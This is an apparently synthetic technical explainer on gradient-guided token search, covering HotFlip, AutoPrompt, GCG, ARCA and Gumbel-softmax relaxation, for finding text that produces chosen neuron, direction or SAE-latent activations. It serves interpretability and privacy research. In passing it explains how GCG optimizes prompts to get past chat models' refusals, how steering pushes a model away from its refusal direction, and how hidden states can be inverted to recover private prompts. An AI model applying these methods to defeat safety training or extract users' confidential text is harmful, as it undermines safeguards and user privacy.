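# Gradient-guided token search for text that reproduces a target activation in a language model

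## Tokens, activations and the search for text that produces them

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In between, it computes many thousands of numbers, which researchers call activations. Usually, a researcher puts in text and records the activations. In gradient-guided token search, the researcher instead picks a target activation, and a program looks for text that makes the model compute it. The program uses the model's gradients, which measure how fast a chosen quantity changes as the input changes, to guess which piece of text to replace next. Most of the techniques come from work on controlling a model's output, often to make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers later adapted them to targets inside the model.

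### One sentence inside a transformer

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-2, an early and freely available OpenAI model, and most of its successors. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a teaching tool, uses GPT-2 because it is familiar, fast and similar in architecture to GPT-3 and GPT-4. Several experiments in later sections also use GPT-2. A teaching notebook from Calvin University runs the phrase "This weekend I plan to" through distilgpt2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and prints the results of each stage.

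A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The phrase becomes tokens 770, 5041, 314, 1410 and 284. Token 284 is " to" with its leading space, and differs from the tokens for "to" and " To". GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and merges frequent sequences into longer pieces. Common words therefore tend to get their own token, while rare ones are split into several.

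The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a table with 50,257 rows. The individual numbers are not interpretable, but the table as a whole has some structure. The notebook computes the dot product of the embedding of " to" with every row (the sum of the entry-by-entry products). The highest-scoring tokens are " to", "to", " To", "To", " for" and " in".

Next come the layers, six in distilgpt2 and twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out as additions to a running sum. Leaving out a rescaling operation, for position i:

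h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ(new) = h̃ᵢ + feedforward(h̃ᵢ)

Attention moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to i, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the vector at i. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. The resulting vector at a given layer and position is the hidden state. For the five-token phrase, distilgpt2 produces seven hidden states per token, counting the vector that enters the first layer, for a total of 35 vectors of 768 numbers each.

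To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state at each position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item, then converts the resulting 50,257 scores into probabilities. In the notebook, the highest-scoring continuations after " to" are "go", "take" and "spend", and those after " plan" are "to", "on" and "a".

The model's prediction after " plan" does not depend on the " to" that follows it, because attention at position i uses only positions up to i. Replacing " to" with " for" leaves the hidden states at the first four positions unchanged, while replacing the first token can change all five. A search measures its target at a token position called the readout position, so tokens after that position cannot affect the result.

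### What a search can aim at

The smallest target is a single neuron. In the feed-forward step, the model multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix and passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function. Ferrando and colleagues use the word neuron only for the values that come out. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) studies one in Pythia-12B, another openly available model. Neuron 5 of layer 10 activates on "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Many unrelated prompts also push it to values of up to 5, and only above that level do phrases about examples account for nearly all of its activity.

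Neurons often mix several meanings in this way, which is one reason researchers also study directions. A direction is a fixed vector v in the space of hidden states, and its dot product with a hidden state is a number that measures how far the state points that way. Researchers assume that a concept a human would recognize often corresponds to such a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) runs German prompts and answers and their English counterparts through a model, averages each group's hidden states at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other to get an "answer in German" direction.

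That recipe requires someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a separate network that learns to turn a hidden state into a long list of values, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the state by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero value. Each unit in the list is called an SAE latent. As an illustration, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes a hypothetical latent that fires only on the token "foo". Real SAEs can have many latents, such as the GPT-2 autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which have about 32,000 for a hidden state of 768 numbers. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, treats latents as more precise targets than neurons because a latent tends to track one feature, while a neuron tracks several.

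A steering vector looks the same on paper as a direction, since both are just vectors in the space of hidden states. The difference lies in the use. With a direction one reads a number off the hidden state. With a steering vector one changes the state while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the addition. Adding the German vector with a positive α moves the model towards answering in German, even when the question is in English, and a negative α moves it away. A search for text can target the model's hidden state after the addition, but not the vector v itself.

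### Two forms of the problem

All these targets lead to one of two problems. In the first form there is one number to maximize. Write x for the string and f(x) for the activation of the neuron, direction or latent at the readout position, and look for

x* = argmax f(x),

the string that makes f as large as possible. Cardoso and colleagues state the problem for SAE latents in exactly this way and read f at the last token.

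In the matching form, the target is a whole hidden state h*, and the task is to find a string x whose hidden state h(x) is close to it. The search usually minimizes the squared distance ‖h(x) − h*‖². Akar sums this distance over several layers and readout positions. The readout positions are in the chat template, the fixed marker tokens between the user's text and the model's reply, so their tokens stay the same whatever string the search tries.

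When the goal is to match an activation h* that came from real text, some string reaches a distance of zero, so a search that stops well above zero has failed. If h* came from steering, there may be no such string, and a large remaining distance can mean either a weak search or an unreachable target. When the goal is to maximize an activation, the highest reachable value is unknown. A string that drives a latent to 40 could be the best possible or reach only half the maximum, so Cardoso and colleagues compare their results with the same latent's activations on a large dataset.

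When the aim is to recover a particular prompt, the strictest measure is exact match, the share of prompts recovered correctly at every token. A ten-token prompt with nine correct tokens counts as a failure. A small distance between the candidate's activation and the target does not guarantee an exact match, because two different strings can have activations that differ very little on a given measure (a near-collision).

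### Why anyone wants such text

Much of the interest comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network compute. To learn what a neuron or latent responds to, researchers usually run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages that activate it most. One pass covers thousands of latents, so this works well for surveys, but it is inefficient for a single newly found direction. It also returns only text that is in the corpus. If a concept and the language of the text are correlated in that corpus, the passages cannot show which of the two the latent is tracking. Thompson and colleagues found that the misspelling "exmaple" triggers the neuron they studied, and that "i.e. for example" triggers it more strongly than the ordinary phrases do. They doubt that a dataset search would have found such combinations.

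An unconstrained search tends to return gibberish, because readable sentences make up a tiny fraction of possible strings. The strings it finds show what can activate a feature, but corpus passages are needed to see what activates it in ordinary use. An interpretation based on only one of these sources is weak.

Some groups instead train a language model to describe activations in words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that one such method, the natural language autoencoder, makes demonstrably false claims about the text the model had read, and that further training does not reduce the rate of these claims. A string found by search is often harder to read than a description, but anyone with the model can check it by running the string and seeing whether the activation appears.

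Privacy is another motive for this search. A phone may run the first layers of a model and send only the hidden states to a server, and a retrieval system may store hidden states of confidential documents. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, point out that such designs treat the vectors as a privacy boundary, assuming that nobody can turn them back into words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt this. It proves that under mild conditions, two different prompts have different hidden states at the last token with probability one over the model's random initial weights. In principle, then, the state identifies the prompt. The proof does not establish how far apart two states must be or make the prompt easy to find, so search is still needed.

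The remaining motive for the search is to test safety claims. Steering can switch off a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and researchers sometimes take this as a sign that the safety training is brittle. But steering requires access to the model's internals at every step, and most users can only type prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) therefore ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether any prompt could produce the same internal state. If one can, a weakness found by steering can also be triggered by a prompt. If none can, the steering result is weaker evidence about what ordinary users could do, though a prompt might still produce the same behaviour through a different internal state. The search needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but anyone who can prompt the model can use the string it finds.

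### Why the search is hard

If the text is one token long, a computer can easily try all 50,257 possibilities. Two tokens give about 2.5 billion strings, which are still feasible to test on a small model. Ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, give 50,257¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷ strings. Trying them all at a billion strings per second would take about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

The search needs fewer trials when the target includes the hidden state at every position. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a program can find the first token from the first state, then the second token from the second state, and recover a ten-token prompt in at most half a million trials. Methods for recovering stored prompts rely on this. When the target is at a single readout position, the search has to find all the tokens together, because they all affect the same number or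 vector.

The number of possible texts would not by itself prevent the search, since researchers have long generated images that maximize a neuron in a vision model, and the number of possible images is also astronomical. Their method works because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. The gradient gives the direction of improvement, and the program repeatedly takes small steps that way. A token can't be changed slightly; it can only be replaced with another token. In the Calvin University notebook, the embeddings that score highest against " weekend", apart from variants in capitals, belong to "weekends", "week", "afternoon" and "evening". There are no tokens between these, so each replacement is a jump that may have a large effect several layers later.

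The gradient is still somewhat useful, because only the initial token lookup is discrete and the computation from the embeddings onward is smooth. One method, relaxation, replaces the token with a continuous vector, optimizes that vector by gradient descent, and then converts it back into a token, usually the one with the nearest embedding. This last step, projection, can undo much of the gain, since the nearest token may behave quite differently from the vector it replaces. Another method uses real tokens throughout. A ten-token string has about half a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, too many to run through the model at every step. The program uses the gradient to compute a swap estimate for each neighbour, a first-order guess at how much the loss would change, and tests only the most promising ones in full. The estimate takes little compute but is often wrong, because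 it assumes a much smaller step than a token swap makes.

Even with perfect estimates, a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a string that no single allowed change improves although better strings exist. For example, if a latent fires only on a two-token name, adding just one of the tokens to a string that contains neither doesn't increase the activation, so a search that accepts only improvements never reaches the name. Thompson and colleagues report that their searches often got stuck in this way, and Cardoso and colleagues treat it as the main obstacle for SAE latents.

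The search works on token numbers, but a user types text, so a result is usable as a prompt only if decoding its numbers to text and encoding that text again gives the same numbers. For example, a search might choose " week" followed by "end". These decode to " weekend", which the tokenizer encodes as the single token 5041, so the model receives a different input from the one the search scored.

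## How token-substitution search works, and how it is pointed at activations

At each step, a token search can run only a few dozen or a few hundred strings through the model, so it uses the swap estimate to choose which ones. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to fool text classifiers. Later optimizers for language models kept the estimate and changed the procedure around it, mainly how they choose positions and how many candidates they check with a full run of the model.

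### The swap estimate

Looking up a token's embedding means copying one row out of a table, and copying a row has no gradient. One can, however, write the same lookup as a multiplication. Let E be the embedding table, with one row per vocabulary item. Let u be a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the current token's number and a 0 everywhere else. Then

e = uE

is exactly the row for the current token. Cardoso and colleagues point out that this is what makes a gradient-based estimate possible, because a multiplication is differentiable and a lookup is not.

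Let L be the loss, the number to be minimized, and let g be the gradient of L with respect to the embedding e at one position. In GPT-2, g has 768 entries. By the chain rule, the gradient of L with respect to u has one entry for each vocabulary token, equal to the dot product of that token's embedding with g.

Replacing the old token with a new one puts a 0 in u where the 1 was and a 1 at the new token's number. To first order, the loss changes by the difference between the two gradient entries:

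ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

One forward pass runs the model on the string, and one backward pass computes the gradient g at every position. Multiplying each g by the whole embedding table then gives a swap estimate for every possible replacement token. For a ten-token string in GPT-2, this produces 502,570 estimates.

The formula extrapolates linearly from the current token, so it would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. The estimate grows in proportion to the distance between the current and replacement embeddings, while the error typically grows with the square of that distance. The most extreme estimates therefore tend to be for distant replacements, where the extrapolation is least reliable.

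The term e_old · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, so a program can leave it out unless it compares swaps at different positions.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has embeddings of only two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the string is one token long. The target is a neuron with activation a = e₁e₂, and the search should bring it to 2, so the loss is L = (a − 2)². The current token has the embedding (1, 1), which gives a = 1 and L = 1. The gradient of the loss is

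g = 2(a − 2) · (e₂, e₁) = (−2, −2)

There are four candidate replacements.

| Candidate | Embedding | Swap estimate | New activation | New loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| B | (3, 1) | −4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0, 3) | −2 | 0 | 4 | +3 |
| D | (1, 0) | +2 | 0 | 4 | +3 |

B has the best estimate but does not improve the loss. A matches the target exactly, but it has the same estimate as C, which quadruples the loss.

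The predictions for B and C are wrong for different reasons. For B, the gradient correctly predicts that the activation rises to 3, and the error comes from the squared loss, which falls as the activation approaches 2 and rises again beyond it. For C, the predicted activation is wrong. The gradient treats the two entries as separate contributions, so it predicts that raising e₂ by 2 and lowering e₁ by 1 adds 1 to the activation. But the neuron multiplies the entries, and one of them is now zero, so the activation is zero.

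When the target is a single number, the program can avoid B's kind of error with little extra computation by extrapolating the activation instead of the loss, then applying the loss formula to the result. The predicted loss changes are then −1 for A, 0 for B, −1 for C and +3 for D, all correct except for C. Finding out that C is bad still requires running the model. For a whole hidden state, this method would need a separate gradient for each entry, or 768 backward passes in GPT-2. The optimizers below all extrapolate the loss or objective itself.

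A search that always moves to the token with the best estimate, without checking it in the model, never finds A in this example. It moves from the current token to B, where the gradient is (2, 6) and D has the best estimate, −10. At D the best estimate is for C, and at C it is for B, so the search cycles through B, D and C even though A is one swap away from each of them. If the program instead runs the three candidates with the best estimates through the model at the first step, it finds A.

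### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

Ebrahimi and colleagues worked with a classifier that reads characters, so their swaps, which they call flips, replace one letter with another. They want to raise the classifier's loss, so they look for the largest estimate instead of the smallest. Comparing all letters at all positions takes one forward and one backward pass. An insertion or a deletion counts as a series of flips, because every later letter in the word moves by one place. The program divides the estimate for such a series by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, so that a long series doesn't win just because it changes more letters.

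HotFlip combines several changes using a beam search, which keeps the b best partial solutions at each step. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimates, each computed on the text as it stands after the previous changes. Making r changes takes on the order of br forward and br backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible change would take on the order of brL|V| passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of |V| letters. With a beam of 10, five changes, 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 letters, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exact computation needs about 700,000 passes.

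HotFlip thus ranks changes by the estimate alone. With a beam of 10 and up to 10% of the characters allowed to change, it fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. But this task is forgiving, since many different misspellings will work. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads whole words, they allowed a replacement only if it met some grammatical conditions and its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Under these rules they could create only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

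*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added the exact check. It was designed to find out what masked language models such as BERT, which fill in a blank in a text, know without further training. The program searches for a few "trigger" tokens to add to every input so that the model fills the blank with a word that stands for the right answer. For movie reviews, the best triggers for one model were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

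Each step of AutoPrompt changes one trigger position:

1. On a batch of training examples, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the right answers with respect to the embedding at that position.
2. Take the dot product of this gradient with every embedding in the vocabulary and keep the k tokens with the highest scores.
3. Put each of the k tokens into the prompt in turn, run the model on a separate batch of examples, and keep the prompt with the highest probability for the right answers.

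Shin and colleagues tried values of k between 10 and 100. They leave out the term e_old · g because it is the same for every score at a given position. They propose and test tokens on separate batches, so a token has to do well on examples that weren't used to propose it. After each step they also evaluate the prompt on held-out data, and they return the best prompt from the whole search, which may not be the last one.

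In the worked example, AutoPrompt with k = 3 tests B, A and C and keeps A. With k = 1 it would test only B.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The best swap may be at a position other than the one whose turn it is. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, changed AutoPrompt in this respect. They designed their optimizer, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), to get past a chat model's refusals. The loss is the negative log-probability of a fixed piece of output text, and one step works as follows:

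1. Compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at every position that the search may change.
2. At each of these positions, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Build B candidate strings. For each one, draw a position at random, then draw a token at random from that position's list, and make this one swap in the current string.
4. Run all B candidates through the model and keep the one with the lowest loss.

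AutoPrompt runs all its exact tests at one position, whereas GCG spreads them over the whole string. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change", but in their comparison with the same B, GCG made a model produce the exact target text in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%.

Two details of the published algorithm matter when the target is an activation. First, the algorithm lists k tokens for every position, even if none of them is estimated to lower the loss. If the current token at a position already has the lowest gradient entry, every replacement there is estimated to raise the loss, yet the program draws candidates from that position as often as from any other. Second, the best candidate replaces the current string even if it is worse. If the program draws three times from the list A, B and C in the worked example, it has an 8 in 27 chance (about 30%) of missing A, and a 1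 in 27 chance of drawing only C, which raises the loss from 1 to 4. Accepting a worse string can help the search leave a local optimum, but the last string may not be the best one, so a program should store the best string it has seen.

### ARCA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) addresses a harder problem, in which the search chooses both the prompt and the model's output. For example, it might look for any French prompt that the model continues in English. The objective is the log-probability of the output given the prompt, plus a score for the desired property. The optimizer, Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent (ARCA), maximizes this sum by going through the positions in order and updating one token at a time.

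Output tokens cause a problem for the swap estimate. The gradient at an output token shows how that token affects the probability of the tokens after it. It contains nothing about how probable the token itself is, given the tokens before it. For the last output token there is nothing afterwards, and the gradient of the log-probability is zero. ARCA therefore splits the objective for a new token v at output position i into two parts:

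- The log-probability of v given everything before it. One forward pass gives this exactly for every v, since it is just the model's ordinary next-token prediction.
- Everything else, which consists of the score for the desired property and the log-probability of the later output tokens. ARCA estimates this part with gradients.

Under this split, the first part is zero for a token in the prompt because the objective has no term for the prompt's probability. Only the gradient estimate remains.

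ARCA also computes that estimate differently. HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG take the gradient at the current token. ARCA puts m random tokens v₁, …, v_m into the position, computes the gradient g_j for each of them, and scores a new token by

(1/m) Σⱼ e_new · g_j

Each gradient g_j gives a linear estimate of the objective from a different starting point. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging these estimates reduces noise and gives a better guide to the whole vocabulary, since a single estimate becomes less accurate farther from its starting point. The program then computes the exact objective for the k tokens with the best averaged estimates and keeps the best one. They used 32 gradients and 32 exact evaluations, the most that reliably fit in memory.

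In the worked example, suppose the four random tokens are A, B, C and D. Their gradients are (0, 0), (2, 6), (−12, 0) and (0, −4), and the average is (−2.5, 0.5). Compared with the current token, the estimates become −5 for B, −2.5 for A, −0.5 for D and +3.5 for C. C falls from a tie with A to last place, so testing two tokens is now enough to find A. The estimates are still imperfect, since B is still first and D now looks like a slight improvement.

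When Jones and colleagues fixed the output in advance, the exact part did not affect the ranking, so averaging alone explains ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt. Among the three-token outputs that at least one optimizer managed to produce on GPT-2, ARCA succeeded on 58% and AutoPrompt on 29%. Jones and colleagues report that ARCA was also much faster overall, even though it computes 32 gradients per step and AutoPrompt computes one. When the search had to find both a harmless prompt and a toxic output, ARCA succeeded reliably and AutoPrompt never did, which they attribute to the exact part.

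| Optimizer | Position that changes | Candidates | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam of b | Any | Best estimates, with no exact test | b | b |
| AutoPrompt | One, fixed before the step | The k best at that position | 1 + k | 1 |
| GCG | Any, drawn anew for each candidate | B random draws from the k best at each position | 1 + B | 1 |
| ARCA | One, in order | The k best by averaged gradients, plus an exact term for output tokens | m + k | m |

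Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that considers all positions would probably improve on GCG, but they did not build one.

### Losses for activations

The swap estimate also works when the loss measures an internal activation instead of the model's output. Thompson and colleagues require only that the target be differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors. They use the GCG step to maximize neuron activations, activations along chosen directions, and output scores in Pythia-12B. Without their additions for readable text, their method reduces to GCG.

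For the problem of making one number as large as possible, the loss is

L = −f(x)

which is how *ContextBench* writes it. For a direction v, f is the projection v · h.

A projection can grow in two ways, because the hidden state can turn towards v or simply become longer. With v = (1, 0), the state (30, 40) has a projection of 30, although most of it points elsewhere, while (6, 0) points exactly along v and has a projection of 6. If only the angle should count, one can use the cosine as the target:

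L = −(v · h) / (‖v‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine is 0.6 for the first state and 1 for the other. A variant sets a desired value for the cosine instead of maximizing it. Akar describes a method called Steering-SSR, whose loss, with the desired cosine at layer ℓ written as c_ℓ, is

L = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ − cos(h_ℓ, v_ℓ))²

For refusal, c_ℓ is negative, since the aim is to push the model away from the refusal direction.

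For a complete hidden state h* as the target, multiplying out the squared distance shows how that loss relates to the others:

‖h − h*‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 h · h* + ‖h*‖²

The first term penalizes length, the middle term rewards a large projection on h*, and the last term is constant. This loss therefore constrains the whole state, including parts unrelated to the concept being studied. It also has the kind of curvature that made the estimate for B wrong in the worked example. With a projection loss, the gradient at the hidden state is always −v, and all the curvature comes from the layers below.

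With p for the readout position and ℓ for the layer, Akar's summed loss is

L = Σ_ℓ Σ_p ‖h_{ℓ,p}(x) − h*_{ℓ,p}‖²

He uses four layers for each model, mostly in the middle and later part, such as layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. A string that matches the target at the readout positions in layer 10 may not match it in later layers, because attention at those positions also takes in information from the searched tokens, whose hidden states the loss does not constrain. Including later layers in the sum rules out strings that match only in the earlier layer.

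The sum gives more weight to layers whose hidden states have larger norms. If the hidden states in layer 22 have three times the norm of those in layer 10, the same relative error counts nine times as much in layer 22, and the search will mostly reduce the error there. Dividing each term by ‖h*_{ℓ,p}‖² would make the same relative error count equally in every layer.

A target can also combine several latents. Cardoso and colleagues note that one can add up their activations, but a plain sum is indifferent to balance: values of 40 and 0 are as good as 20 and 20. They follow earlier work in using

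‖(f_i, f_j)‖₀.₁ = (f_i^0.1 + f_j^0.1)¹⁰

which is 40 for the unbalanced pair and 20,480 for the balanced one. With two latents in Gemma 2, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, the search produced a string with the words "Stark magnet". Not every pair works. If each of two latents fires only on its own particular token, no string can give both a high value at the same position.

### Where the gradient disappears

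A probability is never exactly zero, so a loss on the model's output nearly always gives the search some slope to follow. An SAE latent, by contrast, is zero for most text. In the formula that Cardoso and colleagues give, the autoencoder computes z = w · h + b for each latent, where w and b are learned weights, and passes z through an activation function. In a common design this function is

f = max(0, z)

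If z is negative, f is zero and stays zero when h changes slightly. The gradients of f with respect to h and every embedding are therefore zero, as are all half a million swap estimates. The choice of the k best tokens then depends only on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

Exact tests don't help much either. If z is −3 and a swap raises it to −1, the latent is still off, so the score does not improve. The search becomes a random walk until it happens to find an activating string. Suppose a latent fires only if the last of ten tokens is one of ten particular words. With 32 random swaps per step, the search would need about 1,600 steps on average to find one. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG for 50 steps on each latent.

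A simple way around this is to search on z instead of f while the latent is off. This treats the latent as a direction, and the projection w · h has a slope on both sides of zero. Because f and z are equal wherever the latent is on, the same string maximizes both. However, the directions of an SAE's latents are not orthogonal, and Cardoso and colleagues warn that they interfere, particularly at low activations. A search on z may therefore start by picking tokens that activate another latent with a similar direction.

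This is less of a problem for neurons in GPT-2. Their activation function is smooth, so a neuron that is off usually still has a small gradient. Far below zero, however, the function is so flat that the ranking of candidate tokens means little.

### ARCA with an activation as the target

Jones and colleagues define all their objectives on text. The derivation below, which they did not test, uses their equations to work out what would happen to ARCA with an activation as the target.

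When the target is an activation, the search changes only the prompt, so the exact part of ARCA's objective drops out and only the averaged estimate remains. To update position i, the search tries m random tokens there, computes the gradient of f for each, and averages the gradients. It then runs the k tokens that score highest under this average through the model. This is AutoPrompt with averaged gradients and a fixed order of positions. Much of ARCA's advantage in experiments where the output could also change came from the exact part, so that advantage would not carry over.

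Averaging could still help when a latent is off. If at least one of the random tokens activates the latent, the gradient at that token is not zero, and the average gives the search a useful direction. This would happen often for a latent that responds to many tokens. But if a latent fires on only ten of the 50,257 tokens, the chance that 32 random tokens include at least one of them is about 0.6%.

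If the search also had to produce readable text, the program could again compute part of its objective exactly. Readability is usually measured by how probable each token is given the ones before it, and a forward pass gives this probability for all candidates at once. The program could then use exact values for the probability of the new token and gradient estimates for the activation and for the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

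### What a step costs

Let F be the cost of one forward pass and R the cost of one backward pass. With m gradients and K exact tests, one step costs

m(F + R) + KF

Each GCG step takes F + R + BF compute, where F is a forward pass, R is a backward pass, and B is the number of candidates tested exactly. As Zou and colleagues note, the exact tests use by far the most compute, so a fair comparison between two optimizers has to give them the same number of tests.

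Thompson and colleagues worked with eight strings of 12 tokens at a time, with k = 512 and 32 tests per string. Each step therefore took 264 forward and eight backward passes, and a 300-step run took 79,200 forward and 2,400 backward passes. Without the swap estimate, checking every one-token change would take about 600,000 forward passes per string at every step, instead of 33.

Targeting an activation can reduce the computation in every pass, because the forward pass can stop at the layer that contains the target and the backward pass can start there. For a latent in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, this leaves less than a sixth of the computation. A loss that covers several layers takes little more computation than a loss on the deepest of them, since a single forward pass produces all the hidden states up to that layer. Akar's loss needs 22 of the same model's 26 layers, however, so it saves little.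 A loss that includes a term for readable text saves nothing, because the model's predictions come from the last layer.

Whatever the target, swapping the token at position i leaves the hidden states before i unchanged, so the program can also save computation by storing those states and recomputing only the rest. If the swaps are spread evenly over ten positions, each test recomputes 5.5 positions on average. The program needs to run the model only once on any fixed text before the searched tokens.

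A graphics processor can run the tests within one step in parallel, so memory is often the limit. In the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, a run for one latent took about 80 seconds on a single processor. At that rate, covering the roughly 16,000 latents in just one of their autoencoders would take about 15 days.

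## Relaxing tokens into continuous vectors, from the Gumbel-softmax to projection

Most of the computation in swap-based search goes to running candidate strings through the model. A relaxation needs no candidates, so a step can take as little as one forward and one backward pass. Its weak point is projection, which turns the optimized vectors back into tokens. The methods below differ mainly in what they optimize and when they project.

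### Four ways to relax a word

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried four relaxations on the neurons of Imaginet, a small network whose design predates the transformer. Imaginet consists of two recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, each updating a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts features of the photograph that the sentence describes. Poerner and colleagues trained Imaginet on 566,435 photo captions. It reads whole words, so each token is a word.

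Many of the searches targeted the last layer of the next-word network, where each neuron's activation is the score for one word. A search on the "umbrella" neuron therefore looks for the five words after which the network gives "umbrella" the highest score.

Write f for the activation, E for the embedding table and η for the step size. At each position, the four methods work as follows:

- Embedding optimization changes the embedding directly, e ← e + η ∂f/∂e, and finally picks the word with the nearest embedding.
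- Word optimization uses the product e = uE from the swap estimate but lets u hold any numbers. It updates u ← u + η ∂f/∂u and picks the word with the largest entry.
- Softmax optimization keeps a vector θ with one free score per word. The network receives the mixture pE, where p = softmax(θ), so the entries of p are positive and add up to 1. The update is θ ← θ + η ∂f/∂θ.
- Gumbel-softmax optimization also updates θ, but replaces p with a randomly perturbed vector y that is closer to a single word.

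Each method fixes a problem with the previous one. Embedding optimization produced vectors far from any real word, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest one. In word optimization, the entries of u can become very large or negative, whereas a one-hot vector contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The softmax prevents this, but the best p may spread over many words, and the network was not trained on such blends.

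### The Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, developed the fourth method for neural networks that make random discrete choices partway through their computation. It starts from a known way to draw a word from a distribution p. For every word v, draw a number r_v uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise

g_v = −log(−log r_v)

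Then pick the word with the largest log p_v + g_v. This procedure picks each word v with probability exactly p_v. But picking the largest entry has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues replace it with a softmax:

y_v = exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log p_w + g_w)/τ)

Take p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and suppose the noise is (0.1, 1.2, −0.3). The second word has the largest sum of log-probability and noise, so it is drawn. The temperature τ controls how close y comes to that word's one-hot vector.

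| Temperature | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature τ turns y from a blend of words into almost a single real word, but makes its gradients vary more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually anneal the temperature, starting high and lowering it to a small value above zero. They report that several schedules worked well, and that a constant τ = 1 was enough on one task. Each variable in their experiments had at most ten options, far fewer than the number of tokens in a vocabulary.

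They also describe a "straight-through" variant. The forward pass uses the one-hot vector of the drawn word, and the backward pass uses the gradient of y, as though the rounding had not happened.

### Search against corpus

Poerner and colleagues found that only the Gumbel-softmax beat plain corpus search. They tested 160 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer. In the hidden layer, they maximized the average activation of groups of neurons that tend to fire together, because a single neuron's activation function levels off at 1, which makes it too easy a target. Paired t-tests, which compare the two methods target by target, gave t values between 14.1 and 33.6, all with p < 0.001. In the seven printed examples, the phrase found with the Gumbel-softmax has an activation 16% to 43% higher than the best corpus phrase.

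| Neuron | Best corpus phrase | Activation | Gumbel-softmax phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella", next-word network | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| "race", next-word network | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| No. 315, visual network | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |

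The search phrases for the visual network rarely contain words like "a" and "under", and Poerner and colleagues conclude that this network ignores them. The captions are mostly grammatical, so corpus phrases could not have revealed this. The next-word network's search phrase for "umbrella" keeps "under an", which suggests that this network has learned some syntax. For "race", the corpus phrase mentions only horses, while the search also found motorbikes.

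These results show that the method can find stronger phrases than any in a corpus of captions, but not that it finds the strongest possible ones. The study does not compare the method with token swaps, although HotFlip had appeared the year before.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

A small example shows why the other three relaxations fell short. The neuron again has activation f = e₁e₂, and the model has three tokens: A at (3, 0), B at (0, 3) and C at (1, 1). Their activations are 0, 0 and 1, so C is the best token.

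Embedding optimization that starts on the diagonal keeps moving outward along it, because the activation has no upper limit. At (2, 2) the activation is 4, and projection gives the nearest token, C, which has activation 1. At (4, 4) the activation is 16, but the nearest tokens are now A and B (at distance √17, versus √18 for C), which both have activation 0.

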